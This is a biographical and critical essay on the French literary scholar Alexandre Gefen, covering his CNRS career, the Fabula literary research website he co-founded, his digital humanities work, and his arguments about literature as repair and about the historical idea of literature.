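# Alexandre Gefen: the career and work of a French literary scholar

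## Who is Alexandre Gefen, and what posts has he held?

Alexandre Gefen (born 1970) is a French literary theorist and historian of ideas. He is a research director at the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), the French national research organisation, and works in Paris at THALIM, a laboratory for the theory and history of modern arts and literatures. In 1999 he founded Fabula, an open-access website for literary research. In *Réparer le monde* ("Repair the World", 2017) he argued that recent French writers use literature to heal, remember and do justice. From 2021 to 2025 he led CulturIA, a publicly funded project on the cultural history of artificial intelligence. He has also spent eight years in research administration and written a great deal for magazines.

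People who introduce him to foreign readers emphasize different parts of this work. Indiana University's *Alexandre Gefen*, a note on him as a committee member for a 2017 conference in Bloomington, begins with Fabula. Despina Jderu, who interviewed him some years later for a Romanian university journal, addressed him as a specialist in literary theory. His own *Curriculum vitae* is the fullest record of his career and lists his posts from 1995 onwards. CNRS documents can be used to check the later ones.

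### From the lycée to the university

Gefen took the usual route of a French literary scholar, starting with the agrégation, which he passed in *lettres modernes*, the branch centred on French literature and language rather than classics. The state uses this competitive examination to recruit its most highly qualified secondary-school teachers. It does not test research, but university literature departments have long treated it as close to a requirement.

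His first posts were temporary. He did his national service in 1995–96 as a language assistant at Comenius University in Bratislava, then spent four years at the university of Bordeaux 3 as an *attaché temporaire d'enseignement et de recherche*, a fixed-term teaching post for people who are finishing or have just finished a doctorate. From 2000 to 2002 he taught in two lycées in the Paris suburbs, at Courbevoie and Sarcelles. He founded Fabula before he had a doctorate or a permanent university post.

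Gefen received his doctorate in 2003 from the Sorbonne (then Université Paris 4), where his supervisor was Jean-Yves Tadié, the biographer and editor of Proust. His thesis, *Vies imaginaires: le récit biographique comme genre littéraire aux XIXe et XXe siècles*, treated the telling of lives as a literary genre. He took its main title from Marcel Schwob's 1896 book of short, largely invented lives of real people. Gefen was a founding member of the Société Marcel Schwob in 1995 and later its vice-president, and he edited Schwob's works for the publisher Les Belles Lettres in 2002.

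From 2003 to 2006, Gefen held a postdoctoral post at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland and also did some teaching at Versailles-Saint-Quentin and the Sorbonne. He then returned to Bordeaux 3 as *maître de conférences* in twentieth-century French literature, the first permanent rank in a French university. A *maître de conférences* is a civil servant who divides the working year between teaching and research, and can stay in the rank until retirement or apply for a professorship. Before applying for such a post, candidates normally need the approval of the Conseil national des universités, which examines their files by discipline. Gefen later sat on its section for French language and literature, from 2015 to 2017. While at Bordeaux, he was also an examiner for the entrance competition of the École normale supérieure, where he marked the essay in French and examined candidates at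 the oral.

The sources give different dates for the start of Gefen's lectureship in Bordeaux. *Alexandre Gefen*, a list of positions on the website of the Academia Europaea, the European academy to which he belongs, gives 2003, the same year as his post in Neuchâtel. His CV gives 2006, which is almost certainly right. In a short autobiography on the academy's website, also titled *Alexandre Gefen*, he puts Neuchâtel first and then six years in Bordeaux. He joined the CNRS in 2012, so those six years would have begun in 2006. The earlier date would also mean that he held a permanent post in Bordeaux and a postdoctoral one in Switzerland at the same time for three years, which is hard to believe.

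### Entry to the CNRS

In 2012 Gefen gave up his lectureship for a research post at the CNRS, which has no close equivalent in Britain or the United States. It employs researchers for life and does not require them to teach. Its mission is to carry out research, alone or with partners, that is of value to science or to economic, social and cultural progress (CNRS, 2024). It consists of ten institutes (CNRS, 2025). Literature falls under the institute for the humanities and social sciences, long known as InSHS and now called CNRS Sciences humaines & sociales, which has nearly 1,700 CNRS researchers.

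Most of these researchers work in joint laboratories, *unités mixtes de recherche*, which the CNRS runs with a university or another institution. A CNRS researcher there works alongside university lecturers but is employed by the CNRS and has no students to teach. The same person can therefore be listed under the CNRS in one place and under a university in another. Gefen's first laboratory was the Centre d'étude de la langue et de la littérature françaises, which the CNRS shared with Paris-Sorbonne. In 2017 he moved to THALIM, whose university partner is the Sorbonne Nouvelle.

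He joined the CNRS as a *chargé de recherche*, its junior grade, though in the first class. In 2016 he took the *habilitation à diriger des recherches* at Université Paris 7-Diderot, with the title *Le recours à la fiction* ("The recourse to fiction"). The habilitation is a qualification above the doctorate that allows its holder to supervise doctoral students and apply for a university chair. A candidate submits a body of work, usually with a new unpublished study, and defends it before a jury, with a senior scholar as sponsor. Gefen's sponsor was Dominique Rabaté, a critic with whom he had edited a journal issue on the novelist Pascal Quignard six years earlier. By his own count, Gefen has since supervised nineteen theses, twelve of which have been defended.

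Gefen became a research director (*directeur de recherche*) in 2017, the year after the habilitation, and was promoted to the first class of that grade in 2023. The grade is comparable to that of a full professor and, despite the title, need not involve directing anything. At THALIM, Gefen led the research strand on disciplines and their boundaries from 2021 to 2023 and has co-led the strand on contemporary literatures since 2023.

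### Deputy scientific director

In 2017, Gefen became one of the institute's deputy scientific directors. He had sat on its scientific council and on the council's executive committee since 2013.

According to the CNRS's *Guide de l'Institut* (2025), deputy scientific directors are working researchers or university teachers who give part of their time to the institute. They help set its scientific policy and carry it to the laboratories. Each usually has a portfolio of laboratories in one discipline or group of disciplines, and a further task that cuts across all of them. The deputy follows the laboratories' work and plans and answers their requests. Administrative officers prepare the formal business, such as the appointment of a laboratory's head.

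As a deputy scientific director at the CNRS, Gefen had a say in policy and in the life of laboratories, but limited power over researchers' careers. Panels of the Comité national de la recherche scientifique, called sections, assess the CNRS's researchers and laboratories and draw up the shortlists when it recruits. A deputy scientific director confers with the section for his field but does not do this work himself.

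From 2017 to 2021 he looked after interdisciplinary research and the digital humanities, which use computing to publish and study humanities material. He also dealt with one of the Comité national's interdisciplinary commissions. Gefen gives its number as 54 in his CV and as 53 in the academy's biography. Commission 53, on science and technology in society, is more likely, since the CNRS says this institute runs it and lists no commission 54 among those the institute deals with.

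In 2021 he changed portfolios and took charge of section 35, which covered philosophy, literature and the arts. *Sciences philosophiques et philologiques, sciences de l'art*, a CNRS report on the state of the section's disciplines, attributes the unusual grouping to "historical reasons" and includes analytic philosophy, the history of science, literary theory, musicology and aesthetics among them. A specialist in the contemporary French novel, Gefen had to speak for logicians and editors of musical manuscripts as well as for his own colleagues. His CV gives the number of laboratories as 27, while elsewhere he mentions 28 research teams. The difference may only reflect a laboratory opening or closing between the two counts. He was also responsible for the institute's communications.

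In this post, Gefen coordinated *Un monde commun* ("A Common World"), a collective volume on knowledge in the humanities and social sciences that CNRS Éditions published in 2023. He did so on behalf of the institute, whose director, the philosopher Marie Gaille, wrote the preface. The publisher made the text free online and later issued a paperback titled *Décrire le monde*. The book belongs more with his administrative work than with his criticism, because in it a public institution presents its disciplines to readers outside them.

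Gefen no longer holds the post, although his CV still lists him in it "since 2021", with no end date. The CNRS listed him as deputy for section 35 in January 2025, but he was no longer on the list when its *Guide de l'Institut* (2026) appeared in February 2026. In the meantime, the Comité national had renumbered its sections and given philosophy and literature separate ones, and Cédric Paternotte was the deputy for both. Gefen says he spent eight years in office, which would run from 2017 to 2025.

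Gefen probably left during a change of leadership, though the exact month is uncertain. Gaille (2025), in *Marie Gaille*, says her term as director ended on 31 August 2025. By the time of the 2026 guide, her deputy Fabrice Boudjaaba had succeeded her, and seven of the twelve deputy scientific directors of January 2025 had left that post. Gefen's departure looks like part of this ordinary turnover.

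Gefen's deputy directorship has ended, but he remains the CNRS's director of the International Research Center for Fundamental Discovery, a post he has held since 2024. The centre is run jointly with the University of Chicago, where he lectured in 2017. Also in 2024, he was elected to the Academia Europaea, a learned society whose members choose scholars from across Europe. His other honours are more routine. The higher education ministry paid him its scientific excellence bonus, a salary supplement, from 2009 to 2013, and the CNRS paid him its own from 2013 to 2017. He has received the CNRS bonus again since 2024, according to the Academia Europaea, or since 2025, according to his CV.

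### The critic

Readers outside universities are more likely to know Gefen as a reviewer. In 2012, the year he joined the CNRS, he began writing regularly for *Le Magazine littéraire*, a literary monthly for general readers. He continued there, and then at *Lire*, another literary monthly, until 2020. He reviewed new novels and essays, wrote a monthly column on literary life online, and interviewed older French literary figures, including the historian of rhetoric Marc Fumaroli and the publisher Jean-Jacques Pauvert. He also put together special features on Borges, Proust and the philosopher Paul Ricœur.

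Gefen's heaviest workload was at *Marianne*, a weekly news magazine, between 2014 and 2017. He estimates that he wrote about fifty articles a year there, on books, films, exhibitions and ideas, which would make a total of 150 to 200. Few academic critics write that much. The work also meant reading new fiction as it came out, while he was preparing *Réparer le monde*, a book about contemporary French literature.

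He stopped writing for *Marianne* in the year he became a deputy scientific director. His journalism has since appeared in *AOC*, an online daily of analysis and opinion; *En attendant Nadeau*, an online review of books; and *Esprit*, a long-established intellectual review. These publications are closer to the university, and his articles in them are longer and argue more. His author page on Cairn.info, a French platform for journals, lists five pieces by him in the July–August 2021 issue of *Esprit* on the politics of literature, which he introduced with the journal's editor, Anne Dujin. His contributions of 2025 include one on the novelist Michel Houellebecq and another on art made with the help of AI.

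Gefen has also worked in broadcasting. By his own list, he took part in twenty-three programmes on the public radio station France Culture between 2013 and 2025, including five in 2022, and he has appeared on television channels including Arte and France 2. During the 2017 Nuit Blanche, the night when Paris opens its public buildings for art, he took part in a mock trial about the border between fact and fiction in the council chamber of the city hall.

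## What did he build at Fabula and in digital humanities?

Gefen set up Fabula with a handful of other volunteers, and through it he came to the digital humanities. Literary scholars use the site to announce, publish and review research. In *International Colloquium* (2023), a notice for the site's anniversary conference, Gefen's colleagues on the theory committee of the International Comparative Literature Association described Fabula as "an important platform in Francophone literary theory".

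That conference, in June 2023, marked twenty-five years of Fabula, which would put its beginning in 1998. Gefen gives 1999, and the early evidence supports him. The best description of the first years is François Lermigeaux's paper in *Écritures en ligne* (Chapelain, Clément and colleagues, 2002). He quotes the letter, dated 5 February 1999, in which the team announced the official opening. The organisers in 2023 may have counted from the first preparations, or they may have rounded up, since the site was in its twenty-fifth year.

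### The first conference

Gefen and René Audet, a scholar from Quebec, led the first team of five volunteers, most of whom had not met. They talked by email and online chat and made nearly all decisions together. Most of the work was technical because they had to write the programs that ran the site.

Gefen (2003) writes in *The Fabula site* that the team wanted to restart debate on literary theory, meaning general questions about literature, such as what makes a text fiction or what the works in a genre have in common, rather than the study of one author or period. The team began with fiction. ClicNet's *Littérature F*, a directory of French-language sites at Swarthmore College in the United States, listed Fabula as a Canadian site for researchers interested in theories of literary fiction. It mentioned a forum, bibliographies and Aleph, a search engine for literary studies.

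In December 1999 the team held a conference on the borders of fiction entirely online. Contributors posted their papers on the site's forum, and discussion followed there. Marie-Laure Ryan (1999), in *Frontière de la fiction*, asked whether the border is "digital", so that a text either is fiction or isn't, or "analogue", so that a text can be more or less fictional. Gefen, who was then writing his thesis on biography, contributed a paper on what kind of knowledge a biography can claim to give. A notice on the site allowed anyone to reuse the papers if they cited the source.

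The printed book followed in 2002, edited by Gefen and Audet, with a preface by the theorist of fiction Thomas Pavel. People outside the group had already noticed the online version. In *Quelles classifications et quels classements pour les œuvres de fiction*, Marianne Pernoo (2001) discussed how libraries should shelve novels and pointed her fellow librarians to the Fabula conference for more on where fiction starts and stops.

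A second project, on Roland Barthes, suggests how much the early forum depended on its founders. It included an online dictionary that visitors could add to. On 4 May, Gefen (2000) posted an entry in the *Dictionnaire Roland Barthes* under H, for haiku and history. The reply four days later was also from Gefen, who had found some links to studies in English.

### From theory to news

Within a year or so the site had changed direction. In March 2000 the team rewrote its description of Fabula to include spreading scholarly information, and was posting news at a rate of ten items in six days. That June it gave half the home page to news, and in January 2001 it added a calendar of academic events.

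Lermigeaux gives two explanations for this. The first is that the team imitated the web portals of the time, which all showed visitors the ten latest items of something. The second is Nouvelles.pl, a program that Gefen wrote and improved over about five versions. It let any member of the team paste an announcement from a word processor and see it online at once, already formatted for the web. A volunteer with no technical knowledge could post news in a few minutes, while theory took long preparation. Several other humanities sites also adopted the program. It may have had more effect on Fabula than anything else Gefen did for the site in these years, and it pulled the site away from the theoretical debate he had wanted.

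The titles of his own articles about Fabula show the same progression. He described it as a project for an online research centre in 2000, as "the dream of a virtual scientific community" in 2002, and as a university portal in 2003.

How many people used it? For the first fifteen days of September 2002, Lermigeaux went through the server's log, the file in which it records every request. He sorted the entries by hand because automatic counters often mistook search engines for readers. The log held 539,865 requests. He removed about 280,000 for images and 115,000 from search engines' robots, then the purely technical requests and the team's own visits. This left 77,924 pages, or about 5,200 a day. (Lermigeaux writes "nearly 6,000", which is too high for his own total.)

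Of those pages, 57% were news. The directory of links took 14%, the book reviews 10%, the theory workshop 8%, and the online conferences, which the project had begun with, only 3%. Two weeks is a short sample, and a newsletter sent in the middle of it probably raised the share of news. Some readers came by accident. Google ranked Fabula second for "libertinage", and Lermigeaux imagines how disappointed people were when they followed the link and found a conference at Versailles on libertinism and politics under the absolute monarchy. Others came with a practical need. Aristophanes was on that year's syllabus for students preparing for the scientific *grandes écoles*, and the most-read item was a two-month-old announcement of a book on the subject.

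The virtual community was harder to get going. Readers could comment on reviews, but only eight of the site's 93 reviews had received any comments, and the team had to delete some of those as jokes or irrelevant. Few strangers became contributors. By 2002 the team had grown to almost forty, mostly through people who already knew a member, and had started to meet once a year. Fabula had plenty of readers by then, but the people who made it were largely an existing circle of French academics, many in or near Paris.

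### The parts of the site

The menu on Fabula's *general literature* index page still lists most of what the team had built by 2002. It begins with announcements of new books, calls for papers, jobs and events, which senior members still post. On 22 November 2025, Marc Escola, who has been with the site since its early years, announced a new edition of *L'Épée* by Louis-Charles Maurice-Saint-Aguet.

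Fabula also has two journals. *Acta fabula*, started in 2000 and first run by Escola, reviews new books. *Fabula-LhT* publishes peer-reviewed research articles. Jean-Louis Jeannelle founded it in 2005 and directed it until 2018, then shared the job with Romain Bionda, who has run it alone since 2022. Guest editors assemble each issue's articles around a theme, sometimes adding translations, interviews or hard-to-find documents. Since the eighth issue, *Acta fabula* has published a set of reviews to accompany each theme.

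In *Objectifs de la revue*, Fabula-LhT's statement of aims, the editors complain that French literary studies had turned to erudition, with ever bigger biographies and ever more conferences, and had left the large questions to sociologists, philosophers and historians. They want to bring theory and literary history into debate. They say a historian works by induction from the books that exist, while a theorist works by deduction about all the texts that could exist. A historian of the novel in letters, for example, wants to know who wrote such novels, when and why, while a theorist can also ask which forms of it nobody has tried. The editors argue that each needs the other, because the history of literature includes the possibilities that writers had but did not take up.

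The theory workshop, the *Atelier de théorie littéraire*, opened in 2002 as a kind of dictionary of theoretical concepts with links between the entries. The last large part is the series of online conference proceedings, where Gefen now has most responsibility as director of publication. He also sits on the editorial committees of both journals. Since 2022 he has co-edited five collective volumes in the proceedings series, on subjects from the literature of care to the publishing collective Inculte.

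The same book can appear in several of these parts. When Presses universitaires de France published a dictionary of literary studies in 2002, the team announced it, and Escola (2003) reviewed it for *Acta fabula* in *La littérature moins les œuvres* ("Literature minus the works"), a title that hints at his objection. A link at the top of the review leads to the announcement.

Gefen is a founder of Fabula, and the site offers the opening pages of his *L'Idée de littérature* (Gefen, 2021) as a file among its announcements. In the notes to those pages, he twice refers readers to the sixth issue of *Fabula-LhT*, on the supposed death of literature, which he edited in 2009. This isn't improper; small disciplines work this way, and the site gives the same publicity to books by people unconnected with it. But Fabula is a poor source on how other scholars have received Gefen. A good review of one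 of his books in *Acta fabula* would be weaker evidence than the same review in a journal he does not help to run.

### Money and recognition

Volunteers made Fabula, but it has also had public support. In 2004 the CNRS and Unesco gave the project their Argos–Denis Diderot prize for spreading scientific knowledge. A larger sum came from the national fund for open science, for a project that Gefen dates to 2020–2023. According to Ouvrir la science's *Fabula 2020*, the grant was 175,400 euros over thirty months. THALIM received the money, with Gefen's former laboratory in Paris and the University of Lausanne as partners.

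Much of it was for maintenance that readers rarely notice. The team was to make the site easier to find through search engines, including ISIDORE, the French search engine for the humanities and social sciences. It was also to provide English translations, PDF versions and DOIs, the permanent identifiers that let scholars cite an online article even if its address changes. Among the visible results, Escola's 2003 review now has a DOI and an automatically generated PDF, and the aims of *Fabula-LhT* are available in English.

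The more ambitious part was a set of text-mining tools. They included an interface that let other people's programs query the site, and software to display the results as graphics. Fabula had by then collected two decades of reviews, articles and announcements, and a researcher who could search all of it at once might study how French criticism had changed. Gefen titled the project "open data of literary criticism", which suggests that he valued this part most.

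By the time of the anniversary conference, a younger group shared the running of the site. The programme from Fabula (2023) lists Bionda, Perrine Coudurier, Esther Demoulin, Escola, Gefen and Matthieu Vernet, but not Audet, as speakers in the closing session on the next twenty-five years. The organisers arranged the two days as an alphabet of theory, in which each speaker defended one concept. The concepts ranged from old ones such as irony to new ones such as "jurisfiction". The final round table included Antoine Compagnon, whose lectures had been one of the site's attractions in 2002.

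### Editing and searching texts

Gefen regards himself as one of the French pioneers of the digital humanities, and the dates support this reasonably well. He was writing software for literary scholars in 1999, and by 2005 he had lectured on the digital humanities in Egypt, Italy and the United States.

His first large project outside Fabula was a complete online edition of *Artamène ou le Grand Cyrus*, produced with Claude Bourqui. Madeleine de Scudéry published the novel, which runs to about two million words, in ten volumes between 1649 and 1653 under the name of her brother Georges. Few publishers would print such a long book for ordinary readers, but its length hardly matters on the web, where readers can search for a character they have lost track of. Gefen and Bourqui wrote about the edition in 2004 under the title "New medium, new destiny", and published a paperback of extracts the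 next year.

From 2013 to 2017 Gefen helped govern OBVIL, the "observatory of literary life", a digital humanities programme of the CNRS and the Sorbonne universities. Among other things, OBVIL put large bodies of French criticism online. One of Gefen's footnotes in *L'Idée de littérature* shows how a scholar can use such a collection. He cites a remark about Pliny by the nineteenth-century critic Sainte-Beuve, and the web address he gives contains a search for "pline". The search finds the passage in a long series of essays, and the scholar then reads it as usual.

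### Counting novels and measuring words

From 2015 to 2018, Gefen and Franco Moretti led a programme called "For an empirical history of literature". The Fondation Maison des sciences de l'homme in Paris and the Mellon Foundation paid for it. Moretti is the Italian critic who coined the term "distant reading" for the study of literature by measuring many texts at once. Even a diligent scholar reads only a small fraction of the novels that a country produces in a century, usually those that earlier scholars thought worth keeping. Moretti therefore counted features across thousands of books, including forgotten ones.

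In the same years Gefen ran the digital side of Aude Leblond's three-year project on the history of the chapter. He spoke in Montreal in 2017 about chapters in the novels that amateurs publish on the website Wattpad, and at Cerisy in 2018, at the end of the project, about two centuries of French novels. He called the second talk "first quantitative explorations". He and Marianne Reboul then published an article in the journal *Semiotica* (2019) on which methods cultural history should use in the age of big data. He was also a deputy member of the management committee of a European network for distant reading until 2022.

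Historians of ideas often want to find out when a word changed its meaning, which is a harder task than counting chapters. Researchers commonly use word vectors for this, on the principle that words with similar meanings appear alongside similar words. For example, *littérature* in older French could mean learning in general, and only later came to mean mainly poems, plays and novels.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the word occurs 12 times near "erudition" and 5 times near "novel" in texts from 1750, and 5 times near "erudition" and 12 times near "novel" in texts from 1850. Each pair of counts is a vector, which can be drawn as an arrow on a graph, and the two vectors are compared by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 12 × 5 + 5 × 12 = 120, then divides by the product of the arrows' lengths,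 13 × 13 = 169. The result is about 0.71. A value of 1 would mean that the word occurred near "erudition" and "novel" in the same proportions in both periods, so 0.71 suggests a change. If the word had only become twice as common, with counts of 24 and 10, the result would still have been 1. Real studies use many more neighbouring words, and software condenses the counts into perhaps a few hundred numbers for each word.

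Critics of distant reading often object, rightly, that a figure such as 0.71 does not explain why the word changed. The figure may even result from the choice of texts, if the 1850 collection contains more reviews of novels than the 1750 one. A careful researcher therefore checks that the two collections are comparable, then goes back to the sentences in which the word occurs. Used this way, the measurement helps the researcher decide where to read, and it can show that a change went beyond the few famous authors a critic would have quoted anyway. It cannot establish whether a novel is good or what a particular irony means.

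Gefen's own practice fits this division of labour. *L'Idée de littérature* is about what people mean by the word "literature", and it opens with quotations rather than statistics. Gefen quotes about ten journalists, writers and others who argued over Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize in 2016. The quotations can show which arguments people were making, and Gefen sorts them well, but they can't show how common each argument was, which a count of the press coverage could have done.

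He has often written about how the use of numbers affects literary study. In 2015 he edited an issue of the review *Critique* on the digital humanities, "Des chiffres et des lettres", named after a long-running television game of sums and spelling. That year he also published an article in the journal *Socio* on what the field means for the theory of knowledge. A later essay in *Neohelicon* (2024) discusses "theoretical thinking" alongside "statistical thinking". He and the designer Guillemette Crozet made *La Littérature, une infographie* (2022), which presents literature in charts and diagrams for general readers.

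His synthesis of the field, *Humanités numériques* (2026), is subtitled "Knowledge and teaching in the age of AI". When he began, digital work in literature meant putting texts online and making them searchable. In the Moretti years, scholars also began to measure them. Large language models can now summarize and comment on the texts as well, and in November 2026 Gefen spoke at a digital humanities conference in Lille about what AI changes in the field.

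## What does he argue about literature?

Gefen's main claim is that French writers and readers now expect literature to do something for people. He thinks the older ideal of a pure art that serves no outside purpose lasted only about two centuries. He came to this view from a narrower subject, books that imagine the lives of real people.

### Imagined lives

Critics call such books biofiction. Biographers are expected to answer for the facts, but Marcel Schwob, the subject of Gefen's early work, rejected that duty in 1896. He wrote that the biographer's art lies in choosing, and that a biographer need not worry about being true as long as the life he creates is like no other. Schwob wanted what belonged to one person alone, unlike the lives of saints and heroes, which had given readers a shared example.

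*Inventer une vie ; réinventer la littérature* (Gasnot, 2017) reviews Gefen's *Inventer une vie* ("Inventing a Life", 2015). Gefen's earlier anthology of imagined lives went back to Plutarch, but this essay starts in the eighteenth century, with Diderot on La Fontaine. It connects the form with modern individualism, particularly the belief that every individual is an exception. Gefen distinguishes two ways of writing a life. A "duplicative" account copies the world in as much detail as possible. In a "suppletive" account, the writer starts from the gaps in what anyone can know and either fills them or deliberately leaves them open.

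Patrick Modiano's *Dora Bruder* (1997) is a good example of a book that leaves a gap in someone's life unfilled. Modiano came across a wartime newspaper notice about a missing girl in Paris, a Jewish teenager whom the Nazis later murdered at Auschwitz, and he searched the archives for her. He found addresses and registers, but not where she went when she ran away. He doesn't invent the scene, as a novelist normally would, or note the lack of documents and move on, as a biographer would. Instead, he treats the missing time as the part of her life that nobody can take from her. Gefen calls this "romanesque sans roman", the appeal of a novel without the novel.

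Gasnot doubts that biofiction is a genre, because the books differ so much. He points out that Dominique Rabaté, who later sponsored Gefen's habilitation, had put the word "genre" in quotation marks. Gefen partly concedes this in his last chapter, where he treats "the biographical" as a tendency found in many genres. The loose definition is a minor problem in a book built on close readings of individual texts, but it matters more in his next book, where he generalizes about a whole national literature.

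The move to that book is easy to follow. Twentieth-century critics had discredited realist storytelling, and Gefen thinks biography then gave writers a refuge and a way to write about the world again. Pierre Michon wrote the lives of obscure country people, and François Bon recorded the memory of a young drug user from one of his writing workshops. They hoped to keep someone from being forgotten and to bring readers closer to a stranger. Gefen already found something "extraordinarily optimistic" in the idea that a biography lets us leave our own identity and reach another person.

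### Writing as repair

*Réparer le monde* (2017) is about that optimism. In the English translation, *Repair the World*, Gefen (2024) argues that a "therapeutic" idea of reading and writing has spread in France since about 2000, with people expecting books to heal, commemorate the dead, do justice to victims and rebuild communities. The title translates *tikkun olam*, a Hebrew expression that Gefen borrows loosely from the mysticism of Isaac Luria.

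He sets this against the "intransitive" literature of the mid-twentieth century. An intransitive verb, such as "sleep", takes no object, and Roland Barthes thought the true author wrote in the same way, treating language as both material and goal. Maurice Blanchot and Alain Robbe-Grillet both said that the writer has nothing to say. The newer writers have plenty to say, but Gefen also distinguishes them from Jean-Paul Sartre's committed writer, because they want to mend society rather than change it. He attributes their approach to social changes. Religion and the big political programmes have weakened, individuals have to invent their own lives, and many find this exhausting. They turn to stories for help that a church or a party might once have given.

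The French edition has seven parts, on the self, life, trauma, illness, other people, the world and time. The translation's contents page lists only six and puts the chapters on empathy under disease. Some of the repair is private. Hervé Guibert wrote about dying of AIDS, and other writers describe a bereavement or rebuild a self after a breakdown. Other repair is social, as when the journalist Florence Aubenas took cleaning jobs in Normandy and wrote about the people who live on them. The last part is about the past and covers writers who name people whom historians left out, or tell their stories.

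Gefen's argument rests on two bodies of thought, the first of which is Paul Ricœur's idea of narrative identity. A person's body, opinions and circumstances all change between twenty and sixty. For Ricœur, she understands herself as the same person by telling a story that connects the two ages. An illness or a death can break the story, and she then has to retell it to include what happened. Novels give her plots and characters to try out. Gefen can therefore treat narrative as a means of repair as well as a record of damage.

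The second is the ethics of care, which American feminist philosophers developed from the 1980s. They start from the fact that people depend on one another, and put attention to a particular person's needs ahead of impartial rules. On this view, a writer who describes a cleaner's night shift with enough attention has already done something moral. Gefen doesn't apply the label to every writer, and he finds Michon closer to Christian charity. The weak point is the step from attention to help, since a reader can feel for a cleaner in a book and still leave their own office in a mess. Gefen says he does not know whether such reading leads to ordinary acts of care.

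Annie Ernaux's work is one example of Gefen's argument. She grew up over her parents' café and grocery in Normandy, became a teacher, and has written ever since about the class she left. For her, according to Gefen, helping means "helping the world" by archiving the present, commemorating whatever dies, and filling a Noah's Ark that never stops growing. *Les Années* ("The Years", 2008) fits this description well. Ernaux recounts six decades of slogans, songs, meals and photographs, mostly using "we" and "she" rather than "I", to save something of a time that will vanish with those who lived it. This repairs memory but offers little comfort, because her parents are still dead and the distance her education put between them and her is as wide as before. Gefen's term "repair" fits her work only if it can mean keeping an exact record of a loss.

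He stretches the word further elsewhere. His material runs from prize-winning novels to writing workshops, guides to "bibliotherapy" and a paperback with a paper band that reads "antidepressant novel". In Emmanuelle Pagano's *Nouons-nous* (2013), a character replaces her lover's pills with capsules that contain tiny love notes. Gefen sees the same paradigm in this playful scene and in the slogan on the band. He is probably right that they share it, but this doesn't explain why one of them is worth reading.

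### The objections

Gefen must to some extent have chosen his books to fit his thesis, since he went looking for repair and let himself find it almost anywhere. He mentions several hundred explicitly therapeutic narratives and says that most contemporary French works share the orientations he describes. But French publishers bring out about that many novels in a single autumn, and to show a majority he would need to know how many of the other works do not share them.

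The dates are also a problem, because Gefen discusses texts from the last two decades of the twentieth century, as Czerska points out in *O naprawczej mocy literatury w eseju Alexandre'a Gefena Réparer le monde*. His list of primary sources also includes Simone de Beauvoir's account of her mother's death, from 1964. Gefen can answer that he dates the return to the real world to the 1980s, and that the therapeutic idea became common only later. This is plausible, but it is a claim about quantity that he might have tested, since he was counting features of novels with Franco Moretti in those same years. Le Lay (2018), in *L'écriture dans la plaie*, a review for the online journal *La Vie des idées*, calls the book a sort of *portrait-robot*, the composite face that police put together from witnesses' descriptions. The comparison is apt, because such a picture can help us recognize a type without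 matching any one person.

Vişan and Danielescu (2025) are much more favourable in *Bogdan Vişan and Ioana Danielescu review Repair the World*, written for the American journal *Critical Inquiry*. They think his approach would work for literature well beyond France. Their one reservation is that he occasionally overlooks capitalism's part in the injuries that writers try to mend. Gefen does discuss competitive individualism at length, but he usually presents the economy as something people suffer from inside. If a novelist gives a voice to workers whose factory has closed, a critic looking for repair will notice that voice first and may never consider the owners' role.

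Reviewers also disagree about whether he is reporting a trend or recommending one. Rentrée littéraire's *The reparative turn* (2026), published on a German-language website about French writing, places the book somewhere between a diagnosis and a programme. Gefen had already answered this in his introduction, where he denies that describing these hopes means sharing them. In a single paragraph he writes "I do not know" half a dozen times, including about whether Ernaux or her readers felt better and whether Emmanuel Carrère's testimony for the sick and bereaved is more than a pose. He ends the book with "both interest and perplexity". I see no reason to doubt that this was his view in 2017. Still, his readers have found it easy to turn his description into a method. Vişan and Danielescu call it a "hermeneutics of repair", a way of interpreting books, and they want critics to use it.

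The same German-language site, Rentrée littéraire, has a more serious complaint about usefulness. It objects that Gefen risks losing sight of how literature works as art by reading it mainly as a cure. He answers in principle that we can read any text both for what it was meant to achieve and for its language, and that the two conflict only if we forget that people can use beautiful language for a purpose. He also rejects the idea that all literature has one function, and he admits that his approach may turn literary theory into psychology. But he studies what writers and readers hope for, and two books can raise the same hope even when one is far better written, so a critic who wants to explain the difference has to examine their language.

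Gefen quotes several writers who refuse to console. Olivier Cadiot says that literature is not a therapy and that writing things down cures nothing. Éric Chevillard invents titles for the "funerary literature" he is tired of, among them "My dog is dead, so is Daddy". Gefen also recalls Jules Renard's joke about losing a cow, writing about its death and earning enough to buy another.

Stéphane Mallarmé, the great example of a poet who withdrew from the world into language, lost his son Anatole and left notes for a poem about him. Gefen suggests that Mallarmé's cold, impersonal poetry may have been a response to grief, and that irony and distance can protect people as compassion does. This is a sensitive reading of Mallarmé, and Gefen says he doesn't mean it as a general theory of where pure poetry came from. But using it to defend his thesis makes the thesis impossible to disprove, because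 books that console and books that refuse to would both count as repair. He would do better to accept Cadiot and Chevillard as exceptions.

Gefen distances himself from the self-help industry. He writes of the "much-touted faculty of resilience" that books supposedly give us, and treats the publicity for a Yale study, which credited regular readers with two extra years of life, as close to caricature. He thinks the demand that each person cope alone is part of what makes people ill. However, he criticizes resilience only in passing in *Repair the World*.

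### Literature as an idea with a date

*L'Idée de littérature* (2021), which opens with the quarrel over Dylan's Nobel Prize, starts from the idea that the old test of purity may be flawed, since so much recent writing fails it. Gefen argues that literature has no fixed essence. He sees it as an idea that Europeans put together at a certain time, and people wrote epics, prayers and plays for thousands of years without it.

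He traces the idea to eighteenth-century philosophy. In 1785 Karl Philipp Moritz defined the beautiful as something complete in itself, with no purpose outside it. In 1790 Immanuel Kant described the pleasure we take in beauty as disinterested, meaning that we enjoy the thing without wanting to use it. Together, these two ideas make it a mistake to ask whether a poem is useful, or even whether it is true. Benjamin Constant wrote the words "art for art's sake" in his diary in 1804, after dinner with a pupil of the philosopher Schelling. By 1835 Théophile Gautier had declared that everything useful is ugly, and that the most useful place in a house is the latrine. Gustave Flaubert then applied the doctrine to the novel, where only style would matter, whatever the subject.

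Gefen also says that a market for books had freed writers from patrons, and that schools later taught the new values to everyone else through textbooks that followed a reform of 1882. He concludes that the whole project of autonomy may have been "a simple parenthesis", and that the critics' focus on poetic language may have been short-sighted.

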